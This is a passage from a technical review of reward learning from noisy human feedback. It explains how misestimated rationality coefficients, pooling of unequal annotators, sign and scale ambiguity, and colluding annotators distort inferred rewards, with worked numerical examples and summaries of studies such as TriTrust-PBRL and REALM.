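When a learner decides between two opposite reward functions, each answer shifts the log-odds by β̂ times the reward gap, so a β̂ that is ten times too high gives every answer ten times the weight it should have. Methods that learn the coefficients can cause this error. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the likelihood does not fix the scale of the coefficients. A consistent source's coefficient can grow without limit during training, until a few of its answers that contradict the model dominate the updates to the reward. Their method passes each coefficient through a function that levels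 off at 1 and −1, then divides them all by the largest.

A source that gives many answers can still dominate when the coefficients are limited. With equal coefficients, 100 careless answers weigh twenty times as much as five careful ones. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on answers from five experts, of whom two were reliable, two guessed at random and one tended to give the wrong answer. With limited and rescaled coefficients, the robot's score levelled off at about 550, because the guessers still influenced the reward too much. Adding a weight that suppressed sources with low coefficients raised the score to about 950.

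Demonstrations can dominate because each one contains many choices. Larian and colleagues, like Ghosal and colleagues, calculate a demonstration's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the choices at each step. A reward function can make an answer more likely than random choice would by at most a factor equal to the number of options. That factor is 2 for a comparison. For a demonstration of 25 steps with four possible actions at each, it is 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, and its logarithm is 50 times as large as that for a comparison. Treating the demonstration as a single choice among whole trajectories doesn't remove the effect, because there are 4²⁵ possible trajectories.

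If β̂ is too high, one clumsy demonstration can cancel several good comparisons. Suppose someone with β = 0.1 chooses between two actions at each of 25 steps, always with a reward gap of 1. About one demonstration in seven will contain at least 15 wrong steps. With β̂ = 1, such a demonstration is enough to cancel five correct comparisons with the same gap. The steps are also not independent. In Ghosal and colleagues' user study, for example, a one-second lapse at the keyboard counted as six separate choices in the likelihood.

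### The price of one mistake

With a high β̂, a mistake also counts against the true reward function far more than a correct answer counts in its favor. The table compares the true reward function, which has a gap of 1 between two options, with the hypothesis of indifference, under which both options have the same reward and each answer has a probability of one half. It shows how much a correct answer adds to the log-odds for the true reward function and how much a mistake subtracts, in natural-log units (nats).

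| β̂ | Gain from a correct answer | Cost of a mistake | Cost divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 2.36 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 9.31 | 13.4 |

The gain from a correct answer is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because the answer's probability can only rise from one half to 1. The loss from a mistake has no limit, and at β̂ = 10 it takes 14 correct answers to offset the 9.3 nats lost to one mistake.

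A source with β̂ = 10 therefore has to be right more than 93% of the time for its answers to favour the true reward function over indifference. Someone with β = 1 is right only 73% of the time, so if they are assigned β̂ = 10, the learner will tend to conclude that the options are about equally good. If a careful person with β̂ = 3 gets 19 out of 20 answers right, this adds 9.9 nats in favour of the true reward function, but a single mistake by a source with β̂ = 10 removes nearly all of it.

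The heavy penalty for mistakes may also help explain why Chan and colleagues' simulated learner did so badly when it assumed β = 10 for biased people.

One remedy is to assume that everyone occasionally answers at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model by Christiano and colleagues in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and choose randomly otherwise. For comparisons, this is Crowd-BT's formula with η = 0.95 for everyone. A mistake can then lower the log-likelihood by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats relative to random guessing, and at β̂ = 10 four correct answers are enough to offset one mistake.

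*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same formula but gives each comparison its own reliability weight instead of one per annotator. Every weight starts at 1, and the method lowers it only when the model clearly contradicts the answer. The penalty for lowering a weight is capped, so the method can reverse a strongly contradicted answer for a fixed penalty. When a language model was fine-tuned with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO got steadily worse as the share of flipped labels grew, but the new method's win rate did not fall.

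Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can work. Even someone who knows the true rewards can't always tell whether a particular answer was reversed. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand and β = 1, they will be wrong at least 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and at least 5% of the time when it is 3. Correcting individual answers therefore works best for mistakes on clear-cut questions, which are also the mistakes that do the most damage when the penalty is unlimited.

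### Five careful answers and a hundred careless ones

Even without this asymmetry, the number of answers and the coefficients can together produce a wrong conclusion. Suppose two people compare the same two options, which differ in reward by 1. The careful person (β = 3) gives five answers, all correct. The careless person (β = 0.1) gives 100 answers, of which 47 are correct. The learner considers only the true reward function and its opposite, and initially treats them as equally likely. A correct answer now adds exactly as much to the log-odds as a mistake subtracts.

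With β̂ = 1 for both people, the log-odds for the true reward function are 5 + 47 − 53 = −1, so its probability is 0.27. With the true coefficients, the log-odds are 3 × 5 − 0.1 × 6 = 14.4, or odds of about 1.8 million to 1 in its favour. Ignoring the careless person and keeping β̂ = 1 for the careful one would still give odds of 148 to 1.

This takes only a little bad luck. The careful person gets all five answers right 78% of the time, and the careless person gets 47 or fewer right about 16% of the time.

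Collecting more careless answers makes the learner wrong more often at first, then less often. If the careful person's five answers are correct, a learner with equal coefficients picks the wrong reward function 9% of the time with 20 careless answers, 16% with 100, 11% with 400 and 4% with 1,000. The error rate eventually falls because the careless person is right slightly more often than wrong. Their average surplus of correct answers over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of answers, while random variation in that surplus grows only with the square root of that number.

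Hosseini and colleagues saw a similar recovery in simulations with two reliable experts and three who guessed at random (β = 0). The walking robot did poorly with 500 to 1,000 comparisons but well with 3,000 to 5,000. Since the guessers provided no information, the recovery must have come from the reliable experts' extra answers and from better estimates of whom to trust.

### When pooling is worse than discarding

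The previous example depends on one set of answers, but for small reward gaps we can calculate how much a learner with the wrong coefficients loses on average.

When the gap g is small, a source prefers the better option with probability of about 1/2 + β × g / 4. Score each answer +1/2 if it favours option A and −1/2 if it favours option B, where A is the better option. The average score is then β × g / 4, and the variance is about 1/4. A pooled learner multiplies each score by β̂ and adds them up. The information in this total is its squared average divided by its variance, which is g²/4 times

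(Σ β̂ᵢ · βᵢ)² / Σ β̂ᵢ².

The sums run over all the answers. The factor g²/4 doesn't depend on the learner's coefficients, so we can leave it out. One unit of information is then what the learner gets from using a single answer alone, when that answer comes from a source with β = 1.

Suppose the learner has 100 answers from a source with β = 1 and 900 from a source with β = 0.1. The information is 100 × 1² + 900 × 0.1² = 109 with the correct coefficients, (100 + 90)² / 1,000 ≈ 36 with equal coefficients, and 100 if the learner discards the noisy source. Using equal coefficients is therefore much worse than discarding 90% of the data. The learner would need about three times as many answers from each source to match the precision of the correct coefficients.

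The next table keeps the better source's β̂ at its correct value of 1 and varies the noisy source's.

| β̂ for the noisy source | Information |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 100 |
| 0.05 | 107 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 109 |
| 0.2 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 65 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 3 | 17 |

As β̂ increases further, the information falls toward 9, the amount the noisy source provides by itself. In that limit, the noisy source dominates completely and the 100 better answers have no effect on the estimate.

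The formula also implies that, if the other coefficients are correct, including a source is better than discarding it as long as its β̂ is no more than twice its true β. A designer can therefore misjudge β considerably and still benefit from a noisy source, but the potential benefit is small. Here, the best coefficient adds only 9 units to the 100 that the better source already provides, while setting β̂ = 1 loses 64.

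Equal pooling beats discarding the noisy source if that source gives enough answers. When the better source gives 100 answers, the noisy one must give more than 8,000.

### Why overestimation does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues argue that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Overestimating β can make the learner almost certain of something false, whereas underestimating it moves the learner back toward its prior. With only the careless person's 100 answers, the learner gives the true reward function a probability of 35% if it uses the correct β̂ of 0.1, but 0.2% if β̂ is ten times too high. With only the careful person's five answers, a β̂ ten times too low reduces the probability of the true reward function from near certainty to 82%.

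Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions in support of this asymmetry, but only one holds in general. It states that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ increases. If the choice falls short of the best option by d, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂ × d), which is why the penalty for mistakes is unlimited.

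A low β̂ can mislead the learner even if the person never makes mistakes. According to another proposition, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂ in this case, but the proof leaves out the sum over options in the Boltzmann formula. The result holds for two opposite reward functions but not in general. For example, suppose the reward gap between two options is 0.1 under the true reward function and 2 under another candidate. The person always picks the better option. At β̂ = 1, each such answer has a probability of 52% under the true reward function but 88% under the other, so the learner will favour the wrong one.

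The remaining proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases. The proof compares only β̂ = 0 with the limit as β̂ goes to infinity, and confidence doesn't always rise steadily in between. Suppose the same option is better under two candidate reward functions, but the gap is 1 under one and 0.01 under the other. After a person picks the better option once, the candidate with the larger gap has a probability of 50% at β̂ = 0, 66% at β̂ = 5 and 50% again at β̂ = 1,000. The proposition does hold for two opposite reward functions, unless the answers are evenly split.

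The simulations provide better support than the propositions. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests on simulated Boltzmann-rational people, the default β̂ of 1 was too high for very noisy people and did much worse than a fitted one. For people with β above 1, the default was too low, but regret was about the same as with the true β. The pattern was similar for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. These results average over only ten random reward functions with two random seeds.

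The effect went in the same direction when the simulated people gave short-sighted demonstrations. Lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought its performance closer to that of the fitted β̂, while raising it to 5 made performance worse.

In the simulations with Boltzmann-rational people, underestimating β did increase the squared error between the inferred and true rewards, even though regret hardly changed. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to all rewards can leave behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that a low β̂ shrinks the average inferred reward toward zero. This makes its size wrong, but the best route depends on the relative values of the colours, which stay roughly the same. A robot that only has to choose a route can therefore tolerate this error, but it may be a problem for a robot that must weigh the inferred reward against something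 else, such as the cost of fuel.

Jeon and colleagues found that the true coefficient did not always produce the lowest expected regret either. They simulated people who chose which type of feedback to give, varied how rational the learner assumed that choice to be, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. If the learner's model is otherwise right and it maximises expected reward, no coefficient can beat the true one on average over its prior, but a wrong one can still do better for a particular set of reward functions.

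### Erring low in a pool

Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err low can fail when a learner pools several sources, because it is based on reasoning and simulations about one feedback type at a time. The table shows the results of using different coefficients in the earlier example of five careful and 100 careless answers.

| β̂ for the careful person | β̂ for the careless person | Log-odds for the truth | Probability of the truth |
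|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.1 (correct) | 14.4 | over 99.999% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 14.94 | over 99.999% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

Underestimating only the careless person's coefficient does no harm in this case. Dividing both coefficients by ten makes the learner less certain, but it still favours the true reward function. Underestimating only the careful person's coefficient does cause harm. Setting it to 0.3 instead of 3 lowers the probability of the true reward function to 71%, and setting it below 0.12 makes the learner favour the wrong one.

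Only the ratio between the coefficients determines which reward function ranks highest, so setting both to 0.1 is more cautious than setting both to 1 but makes the same mistake. In the example with 1,000 answers, setting the better source's coefficient ten times too low also leaves 36 units of information, the same as setting the noisy source's coefficient ten times too high.

A designer who wants to be cautious should therefore lower all the coefficients by the same factor, or lower only those of sources that are probably noisy. Shrinking estimates further toward zero when they rest on less data, as BoRaEM does, could be risky in a pool. The source with the fewest answers would lose the most weight, and it may be the most careful one, such as an expert whose time is expensive.

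### When confident sources contradict each other

A learner that pools its sources can also become confident in a reward that none of them supports. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The options range from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant takes to mean that she values an hour at $9, but her past choices suggest that she values it at about 11 cents.

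Suppose each source gives a bell-shaped estimate with a standard deviation of 50 cents. Multiplying them puts the value of an hour at about $4.56, with a standard deviation of 35 cents. The combined estimate is more precise than either original, even though $4.56 is very unlikely under either estimate alone. Setting one source's coefficient too high would pull the combined estimate toward that source without making the conflict between the sources any more visible.

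Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that at least one of the models must be wrong in such cases, and that the learner should become less certain instead of more. The assistant should treat every trade-off between price and time as possible and ask Alice before booking. Their method spreads probability over reward functions that lead to behaviour between what the two sources recommend. They acknowledge that a learner that assumes less is also less able to act. In their experiments in a toy environment, the method struck a good balance between assuming little and being able to act.

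### How far a wrong model can lead the learner astray

A wrong β̂ is one of many possible errors in a model of a person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in such a model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They studied a learner that picks the most likely reward given one person's demonstrations, and measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions.

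In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is provably a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared distance between them is more than half the largest possible value.

The example uses actions numbered from 0 to 1 and a parameter θ that determines whether low or high numbers have more reward. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and the person overvalues a tiny interval around 1 whenever θ is that low. The interval is so small that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. The proof requires the person's quirks to fall exactly at the actions the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely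 to happen by chance.

Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a more optimistic result:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Here c measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the reward parameters move away from their best fit. The result requires the likelihood to fall steeply enough everywhere, for both the person and the model. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, because going up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between.

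Overestimating β can increase the KL divergence much more than underestimating it. For someone with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the divergence is 2.1 if β̂ is 10 but only 0.09 if β̂ is 0.1. It is at most 0.69 when β̂ is too low, but has no limit when β̂ is too high. This doesn't prove that a low β̂ is safer, because c also becomes small when β̂ is low. The bound also counts a harmless rescaling of the reward as an error.

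Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world or who are short-sighted. The bounds show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the bias, but they are too loose to provide practical guarantees. For example, with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.9 for the person, the formula allows a divergence of up to 1,200. A model that assigned equal probability to all five actions could never have a divergence above 1.6.

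Hong and colleagues' simulations are more reassuring, because small errors in the model of the person consistently led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grids, an agent could take a nearby reward of 1 or follow a more dangerous route to a reward of 3. In a lunar-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Depending on the experiment, the simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning the game.

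None of this directly addresses pooling, but the bound could cover several sources if the learner treated a source's identity as part of the situation in which that source chooses. The average KL divergence would then cover every source's answers, so errors in modelling the source with the most answers would matter most.

### How much of this comes from human data

The four ways a source can dominate and both numerical examples follow from the likelihood, so they are certain only for people who choose as the model assumes. The evidence that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it comes mostly from simulations. Ghosal and colleagues' small user study is consistent with that evidence. Fitting β̂ helped with demonstrations, where the default of 1 was probably too high, but did not help significantly with comparisons, where it was probably too low.

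Hong and colleagues also tested their conclusions on human data. They recorded ten people playing the lunar-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a model of a nearly perfect player and gradually mixed in more of the imitation. As the model became more accurate, the error in the inferred landing site shrank, with no sign that a small error in the model could have a disastrous effect. The test was favourable because they mixed in the same program that had generated the behaviour, and a designer modelling real people has no exact model of this kind to work towards.

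In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) report the largest test on real preferences. They trained reward models on 155,577 comparisons by users of the chatbot-comparison site Arena, and tested them on comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. They learned a weight for each training example by calculating how a small change in that weight would affect the trained model's performance on a separate set of trusted comparisons.

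| Treatment of the training data | Log loss on the test |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | about 0.68 |
| Keeping only the most useful examples | 0.62 |
| Learned weights | 0.58 |

Always answering "50%" would score 0.69, so the model with equal weights learned almost nothing useful for this test. The methods rank in the same order as in the example with 1,000 answers, with the correct coefficients first, discarding the noisy source second and equal pooling last. Driss and colleagues also mixed human labels with labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Learned weights again did better than equal weights, and better than using the human labels alone.

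These weights differ from rationality coefficients because they apply to individual examples instead of sources and reflect relevance as well as reliability. A casual conversation may get a low weight because it has little to do with mathematics, even if the person who judged it was careful. The method also needed 6,796 trusted comparisons to learn the weights for this test, so it is closer to calibration than to a method that works without known answers.

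## Whether reliability can be identified without known answers

Few designers can obtain thousands of trusted comparisons like those Driss and colleagues used. Supporters of joint estimation hope to need no trusted comparisons at all. Whether that is possible depends on how many combinations of rewards and coefficients fit the same answers equally well.

We cannot distinguish a high β from a large reward gap using one person's answers, and adding more people does not solve this problem. If we double every reward and halve every β, the probability of every possible answer stays the same, so we cannot distinguish the two versions with any amount of data.

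Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by rescaling the rewards to a standard size, and Hosseini and colleagues by setting the largest coefficient to 1. These conventions make the estimates unique but add no information about people. A careful crowd judging nearly equal options can give the same answers as a careless crowd judging very different ones. A designer can therefore learn that Alice's β is three times Bob's, but not whether either of them is reliable.

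### What the sources must have in common

When two people judge the same pair, as in Freedman and colleagues' procedure, the ratio of their β values is easy to find. If Alice's log-odds of picking the better option are 1.5 and Bob's are 0.5, her β is three times his. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate the rewards and the ratios between trainers' β values together, without calibration data. When trainers advised an agent on which action to take, its algorithm did better than methods that assume equal rationality, but it works only if the trainers have the same rewards.

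Their comparisons also have to be connected. Suppose Alice compares only A with B, and Bob compares only B with C, with the same log-odds as before. Alice and Bob could be equally rational, with the gap between A and B three times the gap between B and C. Or the gaps could be equal, with Alice three times as rational as Bob. Both explanations fit their answers perfectly. If Bob then also compares A with B, we can tell from his answers which explanation is right.

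Hosseini and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem requires that chains of comparisons link all the options and that chains of shared questions link all the sources whose coefficient β is not zero. Two sources share a question if both have judged the same pair of options and those options differ in reward. Under these conditions, unlimited data determine the rewards and coefficients except for a constant added to all rewards and a common factor that multiplies the rewards and divides the coefficients.

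Sharing questions is sufficient but not necessary. If Alice compares A with B and B with C, with log-odds of 1.5 each time, her log-odds for A over C would be 3. If Bob compares only A with C and has log-odds of 1, her β is again three times his, although they never judged the same pair. Demonstrations and comparisons can be linked similarly when the reward depends on a few features. In the coloured grids that Ghosal and colleagues used, the two feedback types involve different sets of routes, but the same four colours determine the reward of every route.

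### Relative scale in surveys and real trips

Economists faced this problem before reward learning existed, when they wanted to combine what people say they would choose in a survey with what they actually choose. The two kinds of data can differ in how noisy they are. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) and Swait and Louviere (1993) handled the difference with a scale parameter for one dataset relative to the other. This parameter is the ratio of two rationality coefficients in the terms used here.

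Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to travellers who could go by train, bus or car. The data consisted of 255 real choices and 434 survey choices. In the survey, bus and car passengers said what they would do if, for example, more of the trains had high-grade carriages. The survey was needed because real choices could not show how people would respond to a service that hardly existed.

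The scale parameter can't be separated from the other coefficients using the survey data alone. Fitting the survey answers and the real choices together gave a ratio of 1.33 between their scale parameters. This suggests that the survey answers were, if anything, slightly more consistent than the real choices, but the ratio was not significantly different from 1.

The joint fit assumes that people trade time against money in the same way in both datasets, but there is some reason to doubt this. For business trips, the real choices implied that an hour on the train or bus was worth about 1,500 yen, the survey implied 400, and the joint fit gave 560. These figures are ratios of two coefficients from the same dataset, so β cancels out and a difference in noise cannot explain the gap.

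Each figure is imprecise, but the overall fit raises the same doubt. The joint model has three fewer parameters than two separate models, and its log-likelihood is 7.2 lower. A standard likelihood-ratio test would give p ≈ 0.003, but the true p-value is probably higher because many people answered several survey questions and the test treats their answers as independent.

Morikawa and colleagues allowed the two sources to disagree about how much people favour the train or the bus in general. They gave each dataset its own constants for this preference and used only the constants from real behaviour for forecasting. A designer who combines demonstrations with comparisons could likewise give each feedback type its own bias while using both to estimate a common set of trade-offs.

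The rail data also show that a designer can sometimes test the assumption that people share a reward. If Alice's log-odds are three times Bob's on one pair, they should be three times Bob's on every pair. If the ratio varies between pairs, either Alice and Bob want different things or one coefficient per person is too simple.

This check requires records of who gave which answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that without them, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary, even with unlimited data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) cite a related result in their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. When annotators differ, the designer cannot learn the distribution of their preferences from comparisons of two responses and needs rankings of three or more. A ranking of three responses amounts to several linked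 comparisons by one person, which is probably why it helps.

### When the whole reward could be upside down

Allowing negative coefficients makes the sign of the reward ambiguous too. Suppose three people usually prefer A and one usually prefers B. Either A is better and the fourth person tends to choose the worse option, or B is better and the other three do. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Crowd-BT has the same problem, since reversing the rewards and replacing each η with 1 − η doesn't change its predictions. This ambiguity is more serious than the one about scale because a wrong sign makes a robot pursue the worst behaviour it can find, while a wrong scale doesn't change which behaviour ranks highest.

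Hosseini and colleagues designed TriTrust-PBRL for this problem. It learns one shared reward function and a signed trust coefficient for each expert. The coefficients all start equal, and the reward function starts at zero for every trajectory. The first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry step that weights all answers equally and moves the reward toward the larger camp's view.

The coefficients begin to differ as the rewards do. An expert who mostly agrees with the current reward gets a higher coefficient. For an expert who guesses, the average update moves the coefficient back toward zero. An expert who consistently disagrees ends up with a negative coefficient, and the learner then reverses their answers and uses them as further evidence for the current reward.

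The result depends heavily on the starting point. The table shows how often the method found the right orientation in 200 simulated runs with four experts. Reliable experts had β = 1, guessers β = 0 and contrary experts β = −1.

| Experts | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guesser | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 contrary | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 contrary | 0% | 62.5% |

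Hosseini and colleagues explain that large random rewards point in an arbitrary direction, and that the coefficients adapt to that direction before the experts' answers can correct it. About half the runs should then succeed, so this explanation does not fully account for the 18%. Moderate random values did little harm, with success rates of at least 92% whenever the reliable experts were in the majority.

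They then tested all 66 ways of dividing ten experts into the three types. Starting from zero, the method found the right orientation in about 99% of runs in which reliable experts outnumbered contrary ones. Its success rate was close to chance when the two groups were equal, and it usually learned the reversed reward when contrary experts were more numerous. The method therefore requires more reliable experts than contrary ones, which they call the reliable-majority condition. Reliable experts don't have to be a majority of all the experts, so two reliable experts, one contrary expert and seven guessers would meet it, though many guessers can make the result less certain when the numbers of reliable and contrary experts are nearly equal.

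In these tests, every expert gave the same number of answers. Since the first update adds up answers instead of people, one contrary expert who answers far more questions than anyone else could presumably outweigh several reliable ones.

When the condition holds, getting the signs right improves performance. Hosseini and colleagues trained simulated robots on the answers of three reliable experts and one contrary one. In Sweep-Into, a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. Counting all experts equally left the success rate near zero. The best other method, which tries to filter out individual bad answers, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the other methods at most 570. Its lead was smaller when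 a guesser replaced the contrary expert.

A contrary expert can be more useful than a guesser, because reversed answers carry information that random ones lack. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, two reliable experts and three guessers produced a score of 263. Replacing one guesser with a contrary expert raised the score to 533. This kind of replacement helped in three of the four cases that Hosseini and colleagues could compare, though each had only five runs. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

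The contrary experts in these robot tasks had exactly the opposite preferences to the reliable ones, which must be rare among real people. Someone with different values usually disagrees with the majority on some questions and agrees on others, so it would be wrong to trust all of their answers or to reverse all of them. In simulations where an expert switched at random between reliable and contrary answers, the method gave that expert a coefficient near zero or slightly above it.

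Each expert in the robot tasks also judged a separate set of trajectories, so the theorem about shared questions does not apply. A single neural network connected the experts by predicting similar rewards for similar trajectories. Hosseini and colleagues state that this helps training but provides no guarantee.

### Recovering the order of annotators

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while training a language model to answer multiple-choice questions and classify text. Their method doesn't learn a reward, but it faces the same problem of judging annotators without known answers. It assumes that an annotator either gives the answer the model would give or guesses at random:

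P(annotator gives answer y) = e · P(model gives y) + (1 − e) / K.

Here K is the number of possible answers and e is the annotator's expertise, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's e together.

In one set of experiments, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators labelling five question-answering datasets. They tried three combinations of accuracy, such as one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. REALM ranked the annotators correctly, up to ties, in all 15 cases. With pools of five or ten annotators of graded accuracy, the rank correlation between true and estimated expertise was between 0.82 and 1.

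The estimates themselves were less dependable. On PIQA, a dataset of questions about everyday physics with two possible answers, REALM gave the annotator who was right 90% of the time an expertise of only 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe expertise as "only weakly identifiable" with two options. We can see why by rewriting the formula for K = 2, where p is the model's probability for the answer:

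P(annotator gives the answer) = 1/2 + e × (p − 1/2).

Only the product of e and the model's lead over chance affects the prediction, just as only the product of β and the reward gap matters in the Boltzmann model. A less expert annotator can therefore produce the same answers if the model is more confident.

This ambiguity has a limit, though, because p cannot exceed 1. With e = 0.28, the annotator could be right at most 64% of the time. An accuracy of 90% requires an e of at least 0.8, so 0.8 is a fairer target than 0.9, since e leaves out lucky guesses. Part of the error therefore probably comes from stopping training early. The main experiments used only 200 training steps, and the estimates continued to improve in runs of 2,000.

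PIQA questions have two options, so an annotator who is right only 10% of the time is nearly always choosing the wrong answer rather than guessing. When two of the three annotators were like this, ordinary training taught the largest model to answer wrongly, and its accuracy fell to 26%. REALM reached 76%, close to the 78% achieved with correct labels.

REALM succeeded here even though the reliable annotator was outnumbered. The formula does not explain this, because a model that gave reversed answers would have fitted the labels better. Most likely, the language model had already learned many of the right answers in its earlier training, which in effect served as a trusted source.

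REALM also works with real annotators. On three text-classification datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, it beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. Ghiasvand and colleagues chose the most and least accurate annotators for these tests, so the gain in an ordinary crowd may be smaller. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made practically no difference.

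### Agreement with an estimate that the source helped to form

Joint estimation is circular because a source gains weight by agreeing with an estimate that already depends on its answers. This is true of TriTrust-PBRL and of methods based on expectation–maximisation, such as RE-PO and BoRaEM. The circularity does little harm if people make mistakes independently, because careless people then have no reason to agree with each other. But a group that makes the same mistakes can dominate the estimate, since its members gain weight by agreeing with each other.

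The group doesn't have to be a majority. Suppose five annotators answer questions with two options. Three work independently and are each right 70% of the time. The other two secretly copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. The learner starts with a majority vote, estimates each annotator's accuracy by how often they agree with the result, and takes a new vote weighted by the log-odds of these accuracies.

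| | True accuracy | Estimate after the first vote | Estimate after the second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copier | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Each independent annotator | 70% | 69% | 54% |

The copiers win the first vote unless all three of the others oppose them, so they appear to be the best annotators. In the second vote, their combined weight is 3.4, against 2.4 for the other three, so they win every question from then on. The learner ends up with the chatbot's accuracy of 60%, which is lower than the simple majority's 72% and lower than that of any one of the independent annotators.

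Neither more answers nor a better algorithm would fix this, because if we assume that mistakes are independent, the best explanation for two people who always agree is that both are always right. The coefficients also look convincing. Hosseini and colleagues note that when contrary experts dominate, the reliable experts get negative coefficients, which are correct relative to the learned reward even though that reward is wrong.

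Checking whether the sources share a reward may reveal that there are two camps, but not which one is right. Two camps with exactly opposite preferences would pass the check, because the ratio of their log-odds is the same negative number on every pair.

### What breaks the circle

Every way out brings in something that the answers alone do not contain, and each depends on an assumption.

| Outside information | What it settles | What it assumes |
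|---|---|---|
| A few pairs whose better option is known | Sign | The learned reward is right apart from its sign |
| Known rewards or payments | Scale and sign | People value them as the designer intends |
| A prior on the size of rewards | Scale | Real rewards are about that size |
| A prior that most sources beat guessing | Sign | Contrary sources are in the minority |
| One source with a fixed positive coefficient | Scale and sign | That source tends to choose the better option |

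Choosing between a reward and its reverse takes very few known answers. If the correct version ranks 90% of pairs properly, picking the version that matches a single known answer is right 90% of the time, and picking the one that matches most of three known answers is right 97% of the time.

Repairing the damage done by the copiers takes more gold questions than detecting them. Five would usually expose the copiers, because the learner believes they are never wrong and someone with 60% accuracy gets all five right only 8% of the time. Showing that the independent annotators are better takes far more, because the difference between 70% and 60% accuracy reaches two standard errors only after about 180 questions each. A designer who can run only a small test may therefore learn that the coefficients are wrong without learning what they should be.

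Payments can set the scale of β when nobody knows the right answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner who asks people to choose between options with different known payments. If an extra dollar on one option raises the log-odds of choosing it by 0.5, the person's β is 0.5 per dollar. This puts everyone on a common scale only if a dollar is worth the same to all of them. Someone who badly needs the money will respond more strongly to it and appear more rational than a richer person who is just as careful.

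Using a prior on the size of rewards requires no extra data. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a learner could fit β̂ to answers about an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. The estimate then depends on the size of rewards under the prior. If the real reward gaps are twice as large as under the prior, β̂ will be about twice as high as it should be. This error does not matter for ranking if it affects every source equally, but it may affect them unequally when some get easier questions than others.

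Assuming that nobody has a negative β removes the sign ambiguity by definition but doesn't protect against a contrary majority. With one reliable expert and three contrary ones, the learner would adopt the majority's reward and treat the reliable expert's answers as random guesses. TriTrust-PBRL implicitly relies on much the same assumption by starting every source with equal trust.

Trusting one source means assuming more about that person and less about everyone else. A designer could answer some of the annotators' questions, fix their own β at 1 and estimate everyone else's relative to it. The designer needs to answer enough of the same questions to affect the estimates, because a large group can outweigh a handful of answers even when the designer's β is fixed. Hosseini and colleagues leave outside anchors of this kind to future work.

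## Whether reliability belongs to the person or to the question

Fixing one trusted source's β and measuring everyone else against it works only if each person has a single β. Most of the methods so far assume this, treating reliability as a stable trait like height. But a nurse may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly, and some questions may be hard for everyone.

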